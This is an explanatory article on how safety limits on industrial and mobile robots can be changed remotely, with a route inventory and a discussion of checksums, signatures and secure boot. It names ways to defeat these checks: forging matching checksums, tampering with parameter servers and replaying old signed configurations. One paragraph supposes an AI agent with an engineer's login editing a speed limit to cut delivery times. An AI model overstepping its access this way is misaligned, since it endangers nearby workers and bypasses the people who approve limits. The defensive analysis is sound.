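# Remote changes to robot safety settings: how onboard limits can be altered, protected and checked

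## Onboard safety limits and the settings that define them

Robots that share space with people have safety limits on how fast they may move, how hard they may push and where they may go. One part of the robot monitors these limits and stops the robot if it exceeds one, whatever the rest of the robot is doing. Most of the limits are numbers stored in the robot's memory, which engineers set for each workplace and can change when the workplace changes. Many robots also keep a network connection to the company that runs or built them, and some receive instructions over it from an AI model on a distant computer. Anyone responsible for a fleet of these robots has to know whether someone could use that connection to change the limits too.

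### From a proposed motion to a stop

Suppose an AI model or a hand-written task program proposes that a mobile robot with an arm drive to the third aisle and reach for the top box on a shelf. The task controller, the computer that plans and commands the robot's ordinary work, turns the proposal into a path and the path into motor commands. The safety controller, which takes no part in these steps, measures speed, force and position, compares each reading with a stored limit, and stops the robot when a reading exceeds its limit. It applies the same limits whatever the reason for the motion.

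Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* describes the limits on a line of wheeled robots for factories and warehouses. The safety core calculates the robot's speed from redundant wheel sensors and triggers the emergency stop circuit if the speed exceeds 2,100 mm/s forward or 300 mm/s in reverse. A safety-rated laser scanner triggers the same circuit when a person or object enters a protective field around the robot. These fields apply only when the robot is driving faster than 300 mm/s (225 mm/s on some models), though it still steers around obstacles at lower speeds. Engineers call each of these protections a safety function. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an article from DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's accident insurers, the designer must specify each function's triggering event, the required reaction, and the maximum time between them.

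The two controllers can be housed in one device. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023), the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, allows those parts to be separate from the machine's control system or built into it, and they may also perform non-safety functions. On some robots, then, the software that enforces the limits runs very close to the software that carries out an AI model's instructions.

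*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) gives two reasons not to leave safety to the model. First, training on more data makes a model behave more like the people who demonstrated the task, but does not guarantee that it will avoid dangerous behaviour. Second, limits on joint travel and rules against collision are easy to enforce from outside the model, while a model might need an unreasonable amount of data to learn them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn camera images and written instructions into movement, describes how a model that misreads an instruction or perceives an object that isn't there could move an arm into a worker's space. The survey concludes that such models cannot run industrial robots without certified safety mechanisms around them.

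Model makers take a similar position. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* explains that its robot models should stop work when a person enters the area, but that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". When it introduced Gemini Robotics-ER, Google DeepMind (2025) described connecting the model to each robot's low-level safety controllers. As developers rely more on those controllers to contain a model's mistakes, the controllers' settings become more important.

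### Hardware, firmware and configuration

Some limits are built into the robot's hardware. A motor cannot deliver more power than its windings and electronics allow, and a steel block beside a joint stops the joint from moving further. Changing either takes tools and someone at the robot, so it can't be done over a network. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, whose first part (ISO 10218-1, revised in 2025) covers industrial robots, distinguishes mechanical limits from electro-mechanical ones, such as a switch that cuts the drive when the arm reaches it, and from software limits. Hardware limits are usually much too loose to protect anyone, because an arm strong and quick enough to be useful with a ten-kilogram box can also injure the person next to it.

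The firmware is the safety controller's built-in program. It determines which sensors the controller reads, how it compares the readings with the limits and how it stops the machine. It may also contain maximum values that no setting can exceed. The maker writes the firmware and can replace it with a new version, but customers normally cannot edit it.

Last comes configuration. A safety parameter is a stored value that sets a protective limit, and the complete set of these values on one robot, approved together, is its safety configuration. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions*, a page from the manual of a large maker of robot arms, lists ten kinds:

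- the position and the speed of each joint
- planes in space that the arm may not cross
- the angles at which it may hold its tool
- overall speed, force, momentum and power
- the time and the distance that the arm may take to stop

Some of these settings affect one another. If someone sets a short stopping distance, the robot slows down so that it can always stop within that distance. A longer permitted stopping distance lets the arm move faster even if nobody has changed the speed limit, so checking only the speed limit would miss this.

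Makers leave these values open because they cannot know where the robot will work. ISO treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine until an integrator, the firm that installs it and sets its limits, adds a tool, a task and a place. Under power and force limiting, which lets an arm work without a fence, contact with a person must stay below biomechanical limits for force and pressure. DGUV's guidance on such arms counts the robot's speed and range limits among the measures that keep contact below those limits. One factory setting could not suit both an arm holding a foam pad and the same arm holding a blade, because a sharp tool concentrates a blow that a blunt one spreads. For driverless trucks, a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the brakes must stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, given its speed, the friction and the floor.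 A smooth concrete floor and a wet one therefore need different settings.

Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment* makes choosing the safety configuration part of the risk assessment for the particular application. The next step is validation, which means testing on the actual robot and site whether the configured limits protect people as intended. Omron requires the user to repeat the risk assessment for the whole robot whenever its safety components or parameters are reconfigured.

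A maker could prevent most remote changes by locking every value at the factory, but it would have to choose values for the worst site it could imagine, and robots at other sites would run very slowly. People bypass safety devices that stop them working. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function. Setting limits to fit the site is one of the better ways to do this, so I expect adjustable limits to stay, despite the problems they bring.

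### What PL and SIL certify

The reliability of a robot's safety limits is usually given as a performance level (PL) or a safety integrity level (SIL). The PL is ISO's grade, from a (lowest) to e, for how well the safety-related parts of a control system can perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. Each level limits the average frequency of dangerous failures, meaning failures that could leave the function unable to act when needed. Level d requires fewer than one per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million. The SIL is the corresponding scale in the standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Machinery uses SIL 1 to 3, with SIL 2 matching PL d and SIL 3 matching PL e.

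Omron reports 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour (PL d) for the speed limit on its smaller LD robots, or about one in 2.7 million hours of running. For the larger LD-250, it reports 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (PL e).

Designers reach such figures partly with reliable components, duplicate sensors and circuits so that one fault does not disable the function, and self-tests that find faults early. Duplication does little against design mistakes, since both channels may contain the same one. Against these, the standard requires a written specification of each safety function, reviews and tests during software development, and, as DGUV points out, an explicit plan for managing functional safety through specification, implementation and later modification.

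All of this concerns equipment faults and human mistakes, not someone deliberately raising a speed limit. ISO states in the scope of the standard that it provides no specific measures for security, and refers readers to other documents. The 2023 edition does come near the subject in its rules on setting safety parameters by software. DGUV reports that these rules cover manual changes by authorised persons, and that remote access must be limited by default so that it cannot endanger people who are in the danger zone unnoticed. The rules are useful for a technician with a laptop, but they barely address an impostor with the technician's password. For industrial robots, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 goes further. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the 2011 edition and found that it adds cybersecurity requirements.

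*Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes safety, which concerns the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, from security, which concerns keeping the surroundings from interfering with the robot. A performance level (PL) grades safety, not security. If someone raises the limit on a PL d speed monitor from 0.5 m/s to 1.0 m/s, the monitor will enforce the new limit as dependably as the old one.

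### Who might widen a limit

Widening a limit means changing it so that the robot may move faster, push harder or enter space that was forbidden. This is sometimes appropriate, for example when the firm has put up a fence or taken a blade off the arm, and has assessed and validated the new arrangement. Without that assessment, the same change is a hazard. The parties who might make it have different reasons and different access.

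Integrators change safety limits as part of their job. In a manual for its UR5e arm, Universal Robots makes the integrator responsible for the safety settings, for validating the complete system, and for ensuring that the user will not modify any safety measures. The last duty is difficult because the integrator usually leaves once the robots are running.

The operator, meaning the firm that runs the robots from day to day, has the clearest motive to raise the speed limits, because robots that drive faster through shared aisles can finish more jobs per shift. Omron's declaration of compliance covers only the robot as Omron placed it on the market, so an operator who alters the limits takes on the work of showing that the robot is still safe.

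The manufacturer writes the robot's firmware and may keep a connection to the robot for service and updates. It has little to gain from a dangerous robot, but a wrong default value in a new firmware version could widen a safety limit just as a deliberate edit could.

An intruder is not authorized to change anything, so has to use a route that exists for someone else. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues wrote in 2018 that robots often had some protection on the outward-facing network but none on the internal network that links sensors, motors and controllers. They worked for a robot security firm and their observation is eight years old, so it is better read as history than as a description of robots now on sale.

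Software can also hold any of these parties' credentials. A fleet-management program, a maintenance script or an AI agent with an engineer's login can change any setting the engineer can. It could make a harmful change without any hostile intent. A script might copy one site's configuration to another with narrower aisles, or an agent told to cut delivery times might find that it can edit the speed limit. In either case the robot receives a valid login, which doesn't show whether a person considered the change.

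### A fleet of 2,000 robots

Suppose a logistics firm runs 2,000 mobile robots with arms. An AI model on remote computers assigns the work and proposes the motions, and a safety parameter on each robot limits its speed near people to 0.5 m/s. Two standards apply to each robot. ISO 10218-1 covers the arm but not the hazards of driving it around on a mobile platform, while ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) covers driverless trucks and names autonomous mobile robots among its examples.

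If somebody raises the parameter from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s, the robot's kinetic energy quadruples, because E = ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed. For a robot weighing 200 kg with its arm and load, the energy rises from 25 to 100 joules. A heavier load increases both figures in proportion to the total mass, and Omron warns that injuries become more severe as payload mass increases.

Raising the speed limit also lengthens the robot's stopping distance. If a robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s², it stops in about 0.28 m from 0.5 m/s but needs 0.80 m from 1.0 m/s. Suppose its protective field reaches 0.5 m ahead and a person steps into the edge of the field and stands still. The slower robot stops well short of the person, while the faster one is still moving at about 0.77 m/s when it reaches them, which is faster than the old limit allowed. ABB describes mobile robots whose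 scanners switch to different fields according to speed and load, but this helps only if someone has configured a long enough field for the new speed.

At the failure rate Omron gives for its smaller robots, ordinary faults would cause six or seven dangerous failures of the speed limit a year in a fleet of 2,000 running round the clock. These would be scattered over different robots on different days, and each would matter only if that robot also drove too fast before anyone found the fault. A changed parameter leaves every component working. The self-tests pass, the emergency stop button works and no warning light comes on, because the safety controller is working correctly but using the wrong value.

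Raising a robot's speed limit may not make it move faster right away. The limit sets only the maximum speed, so the task controller can go on commanding 0.5 m/s for months after the change, with boxes still arriving on time. If the AI model later proposes a faster run down a shared aisle and the task controller commands it, the safety controller can allow it while someone is walking out from between the shelves.

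## Listing every way a safety setting can be changed

A changed limit may not show in how a robot behaves, so the operator should list in advance every way someone could change one. This inventory is a table with one row for each route, showing who can use it, whether it works remotely and what stops it.

One inventory covers one robot model with one version of its software, because makers add and rename safety settings between versions. The work goes roughly like this:

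1. List every stored value that affects a limit, including values that nobody thinks of as limits, such as the length of the tool.
2. For each value, find every screen, program, file and network service that can write it.
3. Go through the maker's procedure for changing the value and mark the steps that need a person at the robot.
4. For the other steps, work out how far away the person or program could be: in the same room, on the site's network or anywhere on the internet.
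5. Write down what should stop an unauthorised change, then try to make one on a robot that is out of service.

If the maker's documents do not answer a question, the entry should be "unknown", and the operator should assume the route is open until someone has tested it.

### Changing a limit with the maker's tools

Universal Robots' *PolyScope X Software Handbook* (2026) describes how an engineer changes a safety limit on one of the company's arms using the teach pendant, a touch screen on a cable from the robot's control box. The limits are locked when the Safety screen opens. Entering the safety password unlocks them, and leaving the Safety menu locks them again. For the speed limit, Universal Robots' *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings* lists the remaining steps: the engineer enters the new value, taps Apply, and chooses "Apply and restart" in the box that appears. Validation is a separate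 job for the integrator, and nothing in these steps prevents a robot with an untested limit from going back to work.

ABB's equivalent is SafeMove, a safety option for its industrial robots. According to ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), an engineer can prepare the safety configuration on a computer running RobotStudio, ABB's engineering program. The engineer then:

- loads the configuration into the safety controller
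- restarts the robot controller
- validates the configuration, using its checksum (a short number computed from the data) to confirm that the right one is in place
- sets its status to "validated" and locks it

Anyone may create or view a SafeMove configuration, but only a user with the Safety Services right may load one. Locking one requires a separate right. ABB also lists a Remote restart right, which a user needs when working from RobotStudio because the controller has to restart after the download. A user with all these rights can therefore load a configuration and put it into effect from anywhere RobotStudio can reach the controller.

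Validation requires someone at the robot, but it happens after the new limits have taken effect. A user sets the "validated" status, and the controller cannot detect whether that user ran the tests. The inventory should record whether the robot will run in automatic mode before anyone has set that status.

ABB's CRB 15000, an arm for work alongside people, has a shorter procedure for a common arrangement with one laser scanner. In ABB's *Configuration of one PROFIsafe-based laser scanner* (2023), a user with the necessary rights logs in on the pendant and taps Load to accept a set of template safety files. The controller restarts. The user then moves the arm until its joint positions match a stored reference position, and taps Synchronize to give the safety controller the arm's position. Someone has to watch the arm while moving it, so this step hinders remote changes, although ABB did not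 design it for that purpose.

All of these procedures include a restart, which keeps a new limit from taking effect in the middle of a motion. The restart also interrupts the robot's work, which somebody might notice, though it would attract no attention in a fleet that restarts every night. It is a weak barrier against a remote user who has permission to restart the controller.

Some values have a ceiling that holds even against a user with every password, so these ceilings belong in the inventory. A SafeMove user, for example, can lower the maximum speed for manual operation but cannot raise it above 250 mm/s. ABB's options also let an engineer use configured position limits instead of mechanical stops on some joints, which replaces a steel block that nobody could move over a network with a stored value.

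### Backups, parameter servers and updates

Restoring a backup replaces the current safety configuration with an old one without anyone typing a number. The backup may date from before the firm narrowed an aisle, or it may come from a different robot. ABB lets a user at the pendant load a configuration file that is already on the controller's disk, and someone else could have altered that file beforehand over the network. On a Universal Robots arm, the safety screens are under the Application tab, and PolyScope X can import application settings. The inventory for such an arm should record whether an import includes safety parameters and whether it requires the safety password.

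Copying a configuration between robots is also a problem because some values apply to only one robot. Before an engineer sets up SafeMove's limit on tool force, a routine calibrates the torque model of the joints, and the results become part of the safety configuration. ABB warns that engineers must calibrate each robot individually (the CRB 15000 does not need this calibration). If a script copied one robot's configuration to the other 1,999 in a fleet, those robots would have the wrong calibration, even though their force limits would look right.

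A parameter server is a computer on the site's network that keeps a copy of a safety device's settings and loads them into the replacement when the device breaks. It is often the PLC (programmable logic controller), the industrial computer that runs the surrounding machinery. A laser scanner stores its own protective fields, and the technician who replaces one during a night shift may not have the software or training to set them up again, so the copy saves time. The iPar-Server is a parameter server for devices that use PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety messages over ordinary industrial networks.

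Anyone who can alter the stored copy of the settings can change a limit weeks before it takes effect, which happens when a technician fits a new scanner, through no fault of the technician. PROFIsafe pairs the settings with an expected checksum, so an altered copy should not match unless someone has changed the checksum too. ABB's *checklist safety application program*, written for its safety PLCs, also requires engineers to confirm with functional tests that the settings behind a given checksum are correct, or to follow a special verification procedure.

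Firmware updates can change a default value, a ceiling or the way the controller interprets a stored number. On PolyScope X, the documented method is to insert a USB stick and tap "Check for update". The update screen is restricted by default, but an administrator can open it to all users. Universal Robots warns that nobody can recover a forgotten safety password and that the owner must reinstall the software. Anyone able to reinstall the software can therefore get past the password, though the documented method requires being at the control box. Makers that send updates through a fleet channel, a remote connection to many robots at once, do not have the protection of requiring someone to be at the robot.

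### Remote support and network services

On PolyScope X, an administrator can switch on SSH (secure shell), which lets someone run commands on the robot's computer from another machine. The chapter on SSH does not state whether someone connected this way could change the stored safety configuration. Universal Robots also connects arms to a cloud service through UR Connect. Its instructions cover pairing the robot with an account, diagnostics and exporting logs, but not whether the service can change settings. Both routes should be listed as "unknown" until the maker answers in writing or the operator has tested them.

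The same software has a list of network services that let other equipment communicate with the arm, including industrial networks and ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. Universal Robots ships them all disabled and advises administrators to open only those the application uses. An operator who wants a remote AI model to direct the arm will usually have to open one. That service is meant for ordinary commands, but it also makes the arm reachable over the network, so the operator should find out what else it accepts.

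For industrial robots, the integrator's instruction handbook may help with this list, because ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* includes remote interventions among the handbook's subjects. An operator who has never seen that chapter should ask for it.

### Switching between limits approved in advance

An integrator often approves more than one set of limits, such as a fast set for an empty area and a slow one for when people are present. Switching between them changes the active limit without changing any stored number. In the CRB 15000 arrangement, a PLC output activates the laser scanner's monitoring cases, which determine the areas it monitors, so whoever controls that output has some control over where the scanner detects people.

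An arm's speed limit can also depend on its operating mode. Universal Robots limits arms to 250 mm/s in manual mode, but an optional high-speed manual mode can temporarily exceed this. The engineer must first allow it in the safety settings, and the limit returns to the default after five minutes of inactivity. A user can switch between manual and automatic mode on the pendant or through the Dashboard Server, a network interface for remote commands. If the integrator has fitted an external mode selector, it replaces both.

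Each set of limits may be safe in the situation it was approved for, but dangerous if applied in another. For example, a robot might use its slow set whenever a gate is open. If a switch on the gate is wired directly to a safety input, a remote attacker would have to interfere with the gate or the wiring. If the task controller instead reports the gate's state over the network, a fault in its software or an AI model that misjudges a camera image could put the fast set into force while someone is inside. The inventory therefore needs to list the source of every switching signal as well as the values in every set.

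### When a limit becomes unsafe and its number stays the same

Suppose a safety parameter limits the tip of a robot's tool to 0.5 m/s. The safety controller measures how fast the joints turn and calculates the tip's speed from those measurements and the stored dimensions of the arm and tool. If only one wrist joint is turning, the tip's speed is v = ωr, where ω is the joint's speed in radians per second and r is the distance from the joint to the tip. With a stored distance of 0.2 m, the controller allows the joint to turn at up to 2.5 rad/s, because 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

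Then a technician fits a longer tool, with its tip 0.6 m from the joint, and does not update the stored distance. At 2.5 rad/s the real tip moves at 1.5 m/s, but the safety controller still calculates 0.5 m/s, so it does not stop the robot. The tip can also reach up to 0.4 m beyond a plane that it should not cross. Anyone checking the speed limit would still find the approved value of 0.5 m/s.

A joint limit does not depend on the tool. If the integrator had also limited that joint to 1 rad/s, the longer tool could not exceed 0.6 m/s in this motion. Joint limits are a simple backup against wrong tool data.

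Payload has a similar effect on force limits. Some arms estimate contact force by comparing the torque in their joints with the torque needed to hold up the arm and its load. If the load is 2 kg heavier than the stored payload, the arm underestimates its downward push by about 20 N (2 kg × 9.8 m/s²). An arm with a force limit of 100 N could then press down on a hand with about 120 N before it stopped. Universal Robots warns that a robot with the wrong payload or installation settings may become dangerous to people.

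An operator cannot simply lock these values, because ordinary work changes them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* defines payload as the mass of everything attached to the arm, including the workpiece, so it changes whenever the robot picks up a box. PolyScope X therefore lets programs include commands for payload and for the tool centre point (the reference point on the tool). An AI model that writes or chooses the program can also affect these values. Depending on the product, a given limit may use the program's values or a separate copy in the safety controller, and the inventory should record which.

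ABB keeps tool data separately in the safety controller, which protects it from edits in the robot program. For a robot that changes tools, the controller can hold data for up to 16 and uses input signals to select one. This creates a new risk that the controller uses data for the wrong tool. ABB cautions that the tool active in SafeMove must correspond to the tool active in the robot program. If the input signals become faulty, the last selected tool remains active, even if a different one is on the arm.

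SafeMove also lets the engineer choose what happens when the robot exceeds a position limit. It can cut the power at once, brake first and then cut the power, or send a signal without stopping the robot. The signal-only option has legitimate uses, such as warning another machine. But if someone selects it for a limit that protects people, the robot no longer stops when it exceeds that limit, even though the limit's value is unchanged. An inventory that records only speeds, forces and positions would not show this change.

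### Robots without a separate safety controller

All the routes so far affect a safety controller that is separate from the robot's ordinary software, even if the two share a box. Some robots have no separate safety controller. One computer plans the motion, commands the motors and checks the limits, and the speed limit may be a line in a settings file. A consumer or legged robot may be built this way to reduce cost and weight. Cutting power, the usual safety response, is also a problem for a humanoid that balances on two legs, because it may fall on the person beside it.

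On such a robot, anyone who can update the software or run a program on that computer may be able to widen a limit or remove the check. A password on the settings screen doesn't block either route. If the AI model runs on the same computer, a fault in the model's software might also delay the check or stop it from running.

The maker's documents should show which kind of robot it is. Hartmann and colleagues explain that ISO 10218-1 now requires the maker of an industrial robot to describe every safety function in the handbook, including its performance level or safety integrity level, its inputs and outputs, and its response time. If the handbook for a humanoid gives a top walking speed but no safety function or performance level, the operator can't tell from it whether anything independent enforces that speed. The operator should then record the speed as an ordinary software setting and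 keep people safe in some other way, for example with a fence.

An engineer can test a speed limit by hanging the robot from a frame, commanding a speed slightly above the limit and checking whether the robot rejects the command. A rejection shows that some software applied the limit, but not that the limit would still apply after someone changed the software.

### The threat assessment that ISO 10218 requires

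Since 2025, makers and integrators of industrial robots have had a formal reason to list the ways a safety setting can be changed. Hartmann and colleagues report that clause 5.1.16 of ISO 10218-1 requires the maker to carry out a cyber threat assessment to work out who could interfere with the robot, how and with what result. The clause also covers secure communication interfaces, user authentication and, if the assessment finds that a threat may lead to a security risk, encrypted protocols. Clause 5.2.16 of ISO 10218-2 requires the integrator to assess threats to the finished installation and take measures against unauthorised access to its controls.

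Much depends on how well the maker or integrator does the assessment, since someone who overlooks the parameter server will find no threats there. A contributor to the trade publication ELE Times, who describes taking part in the drafting, reports that the standard refers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on security for safety-related controls, which in turn refers to the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. The contributor would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 but considers the result good.

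Other clauses cover the indirect routes. Both parts of the standard have separate clauses on setting the tool centre point and the payload. Part 2 also has a clause on parameterization that requires safety parameters to be protected against unauthorised change.

Many robots are outside the standard, however. ISO excludes from Part 1:

- robots made before its publication in February 2025
- service robots in places open to the public, and consumer products
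- medical, military, police, underwater and space robots
- robots that lift or carry people

Warehouses count as industrial environments, so working in one does not exclude the logistics firm's 2,000 robots from the standard. But if the firm bought half of them in 2023, the standard did not require the maker to carry out a threat assessment for that half. The standard applies to the newer half, but Part 2 repeats Part 1's exclusion of driving hazards. A wheeled robot with no arm is not an industrial robot under the standard's definition. A humanoid in a factory probably does meet the definition, since its arms are manipulators on a mobile platform, but the same exclusion would cover the hazards of its walking.

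An operator can ask the maker and the integrator for their assessments and compare them with its own inventory. For robots the standard doesn't cover, the inventory may be the only assessment anyone has made.

### The inventory

The table below is a starting point for a fleet like the logistics firm's. Its entries are general, and the operator should replace them with details from the maker's documentation and from tests of each model.

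| Route | Who can use it | Does it work remotely? | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach pendant | Anyone at the robot with the safety password or the necessary rights | No, unless a remote tool can operate the screen | Password or user rights; colleagues who notice the restart |
| Engineering software on a laptop | A user with the right to load a safety configuration | Yes, wherever the software can reach the controller | User rights; network barriers; any step that needs a person at the robot |
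| Restored backup or imported file | Whoever may load the file, and whoever can alter it beforehand | Partly: someone can alter the file remotely even if loading it requires a person at the robot | Rights to load; comparison with the approved configuration |
| Parameter server | Whoever can write to the stored copy | Yes, if the server is on a reachable network; the change takes effect when someone replaces the device | Expected checksum; functional test after the replacement |
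| Firmware update or reinstallation | The maker, and anyone who can install software | Depends on the product: by USB stick at the robot, or through the fleet channel | Administrator password; checks on the origin of the update; new validation |
| Remote support and network services | Service staff, administrators and anyone with their credentials | Yes | Keeping the services switched off when nobody needs them |
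| Switch to another approved set of limits | Whoever controls the switching signal | Often, if the signal comes over a network | A safety input wired directly to the gate or sensor |
| Tool and payload data | The robot program, and so the task controller and sometimes an AI model | Yes | Separate tool data in the safety controller; payload checks; joint speed limits |
| Response to a violation | Anyone who can edit the safety configuration | Same as for the other safety settings | Comparing the complete configuration, not only the limits |
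| Software on a robot without a safety controller | Anyone who can change that software | Yes, if the robot accepts remote logins or updates | Hardware limits; keeping people out of reach |

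## Detecting altered settings with checksums and digital signatures

Several of the routes for altering settings in the inventory can be closed only by comparing a robot's settings with the configuration the integrator approved. Nobody can compare every value by eye before each shift, so robots reduce the whole safety configuration to a short code. The strength of this check depends on who could have produced a matching code.

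### How a technician uses a checksum

Details differ between makers, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. The integrator finishes setting the limits, and the safety controller reads the safety configuration from its memory as one long string of bits.
2. The controller puts the string through a fixed calculation that gives a short number, the checksum. A common choice is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which divides the string by a fixed binary number and keeps the remainder.
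3. The controller stores the checksum and displays it, as four characters if it is 16 bits long or eight if it is 32.
4. The integrator validates the limits on site and writes the checksum in the validation report.
5. At every start, the controller repeats the calculation and refuses to run if the result differs from the stored checksum.
6. A technician who later wants to know whether anyone has changed the limits compares the display with the report.

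The controller's comparison at startup detects a failing memory chip or an interrupted download, but not a limit raised through the ordinary settings menu, because the controller then stores a new checksum to match. The technician's comparison with the report can detect this change.

A different checksum shows that something has changed but not what. To find out, the technician needs a record of the approved values. Hartmann and colleagues report that the integrator's handbook must now include the parameter settings of the safety functions, so it can serve as this record.

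A checksum detects changes only to the values used to calculate it. If the maker left out the tool length or the choice of input signal for a gate, someone could change either without changing the checksum. The operator can find out which values are covered by changing them one at a time on a robot that is out of service and checking whether the displayed checksum changes.

### How often an accidental error escapes

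A 16-bit checksum can take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values. If an error scrambles the configuration at random, each value is about equally likely, so the chance that the checksum stays the same is about one in 65,536. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² values, which lowers the chance to about one in 4.3 billion.

If each of the logistics firm's 2,000 robots suffered one random error in its stored settings every year, 16-bit checksums would fail to detect an error about once in 33 years, and 32-bit checksums about once in two million years. A well-chosen CRC detects every error that flips a single bit.

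These figures make checksums a good defence against faults, which is the purpose engineers designed them for.

### Why the arithmetic does not cover deliberate changes

The one-in-65,536 figure assumes that the error is random. Someone who changes a setting deliberately can calculate the matching checksum, because the function is public and uses no secret. Anyone who can write to the robot's memory can therefore store a new limit with its correct checksum, and the startup check will pass.

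The technician with the validation report would still see a different checksum on the display, unless the person had also changed the settings in a way that kept the checksum the same. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose the checksum adds up all the values, and the configuration contains a speed of 500, a force of 100 and a spare entry of 700 that no function uses, for a total of 1,300. Raising the speed to 1,000 and lowering the spare entry to 200 leaves the total unchanged. A CRC is harder to work out by hand, but its arithmetic is just as predictable.

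Even without that arithmetic, a computer could try variants until one matched. At a million variants a second, trying 65,536 would take less than a tenth of a second, and trying 4.3 billion would take about 72 minutes. A longer checksum therefore gives much better protection against faults, but hardly any against someone with time to search for a match.

In 2017, security researchers showed that the checksum on a collaborative robot's display did not reveal a deliberate change to its safety settings. Confirmation that an arm displays a checksum is therefore not enough, and an operator should also ask the maker how the current software calculates it, whether the calculation uses a secret key and, if so, which software version introduced the key.

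### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is also a short code calculated by a public function, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same result. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash. At a trillion attempts a second, finding a different configuration that matches a given hash would take more than 10⁵⁷ years.

The hash is useful only if the reference copy is somewhere an attacker cannot write. If the robot stores the hash next to the configuration, anyone who can change one can change the other, just as with a checksum. A hash in a validation report on another computer is much better evidence. The technician also has to compare the whole hash. If the robot calculates 256 bits but displays only four characters, the comparison covers only 16 bits, and the chance of a match is back to one in 65,536.

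A keyed authentication code is calculated from both the configuration and a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce the right code. Two standard types are HMAC, which is built on a hash, and CMAC, which is built on a cipher. If a safety controller stores such a code with its settings and no other device holds the key, the code will no longer match after someone edits the settings on a memory card in another computer. But the controller calculates a new, valid code for any change made through its own menu, so a valid code proves only that the controller wrote the settings, not that the integrator approved them.

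Authentication codes also create a problem in a fleet, because the device that checks a code needs the same key as the device that made it. If 2,000 robots share a key, someone who extracts it from one stolen robot can make valid codes for the other 1,999. Giving each robot its own key limits the damage, but the operator then has to protect 2,000 keys.

The integrator digitally signs the configuration with a secret (private) key, and the robots check the signature with a public key that can't produce signatures. A thief who takes a robot apart therefore finds nothing that could be used to approve new limits. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the limits are right, because an integrator could type 5.0 instead of 0.5 and sign the mistake.

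| Tool | Secret needed to make it | What a match proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | None | An accidental change is very unlikely | Anyone can make a matching one |
| Cryptographic hash | None | The data is the same as when someone recorded the reference hash | Someone replaces the reference hash too |
| Keyed authentication code | A key that maker and checker share | A holder of the key produced the code for this data | Every device that checks codes can also make them |
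| Digital signature | A private key that only the signer holds | A holder of the private key signed this data | Someone steals the private key, replaces the public key or reuses an old signed file |

### Checking a signature on the safety controller

A robot that accepts only signed safety configurations could work as follows:

1. The integrator puts the approved values in a file with the robot's serial number, a version number and a label identifying it as a safety configuration, and signs the whole file.
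2. A USB stick, a laptop or the fleet channel carries the file to the robot. The signature is separate from the route, so an insecure route cannot alter the file unnoticed.
3. The safety controller copies the file into memory that no other part of the robot can write to. Otherwise somebody could swap the file between the check and its use.
4. The controller calculates the hash of its copy and uses the stored public key to check the signature against it.
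5. It checks the label, serial number and version, and whether every value is within the ceilings in its firmware.
6. If everything passes, it installs the copy and keeps the robot out of automatic operation until someone has validated the new limits. If anything fails, it keeps the old configuration and reports the failure.

Checking the serial number prevents a script from copying one robot's settings to another with different calibration data. Upper limits on the settings could catch a value such as the 5.0 that the integrator signed.

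Verifying a checksum or signature takes computing time, which must not delay the controller's reaction to a person. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard (prEN 50742) on protecting machines against corrupted software and data, requires designers to verify that cryptography does not create a hazard by slowing a safety function. A 50-millisecond delay in stopping would let a robot moving at 2 m/s travel another 10 cm. Checking new files only while the robot is stationary avoids most of this problem. Repeated checks during operation can run in the background, at a lower priority than the safety functions.

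Digital signatures are harder to apply to typed changes. An engineer who enters a new speed limit on the teach pendant produces no signed file, so if the controller accepts the typed value with only a password, signatures protect only settings loaded from files. The controller could instead export the proposed values and wait for a signed file, but a technician on a night shift may then have to wait until morning for a signature.

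Requiring a signature only for widening a limit works for speed limits but not for payload settings, because too low a payload value hides part of the arm's downward push and too high a value hides part of its upward push.

### Secure boot

The safety controller's firmware checks the signature, so someone who can replace the firmware can remove the check. They can also make the screen display whatever checksum the technician expects. Signing therefore protects the settings only if the firmware is protected too.

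Secure boot checks each program before it runs. The first program to run is small and cannot be rewritten after manufacture. It uses a public key, also fixed at manufacture, to check the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the safety firmware. The firmware then checks the safety configuration. In some designs the checks stop at the firmware, so the safety limits may have been altered even though the firmware is authentic.

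Secure boot checks the software at startup. If an attacker changes a program in memory while the robot is running, the change goes undetected until the next restart or until a periodic check finds it, so a robot that runs for weeks without restarting also needs periodic checks.

The designer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. CENELEC's two examples are entering a safe state and rolling back to an earlier version. For a single arm, staying off is usually the right choice. In a fleet, if every robot stays off after a failed check, one badly signed update can stop all 2,000 at once, which is a reason to return to the last working version instead. But that version may contain a weakness the maker has since fixed, or have limits that no longer suit the site.

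### Old settings with valid signatures

A signature on old settings remains valid after the integrator changes them. Suppose the logistics firm had a fenced area in January, and the integrator signed version 7 of a robot's configuration with a limit of 1.0 m/s. In March the firm removed the fence and the integrator signed version 8, with a limit of 0.5 m/s. Anyone who has kept version 7 can still load it in April, because its signature is genuine, its serial number is right, and 1.0 m/s is within the firmware's ceiling.

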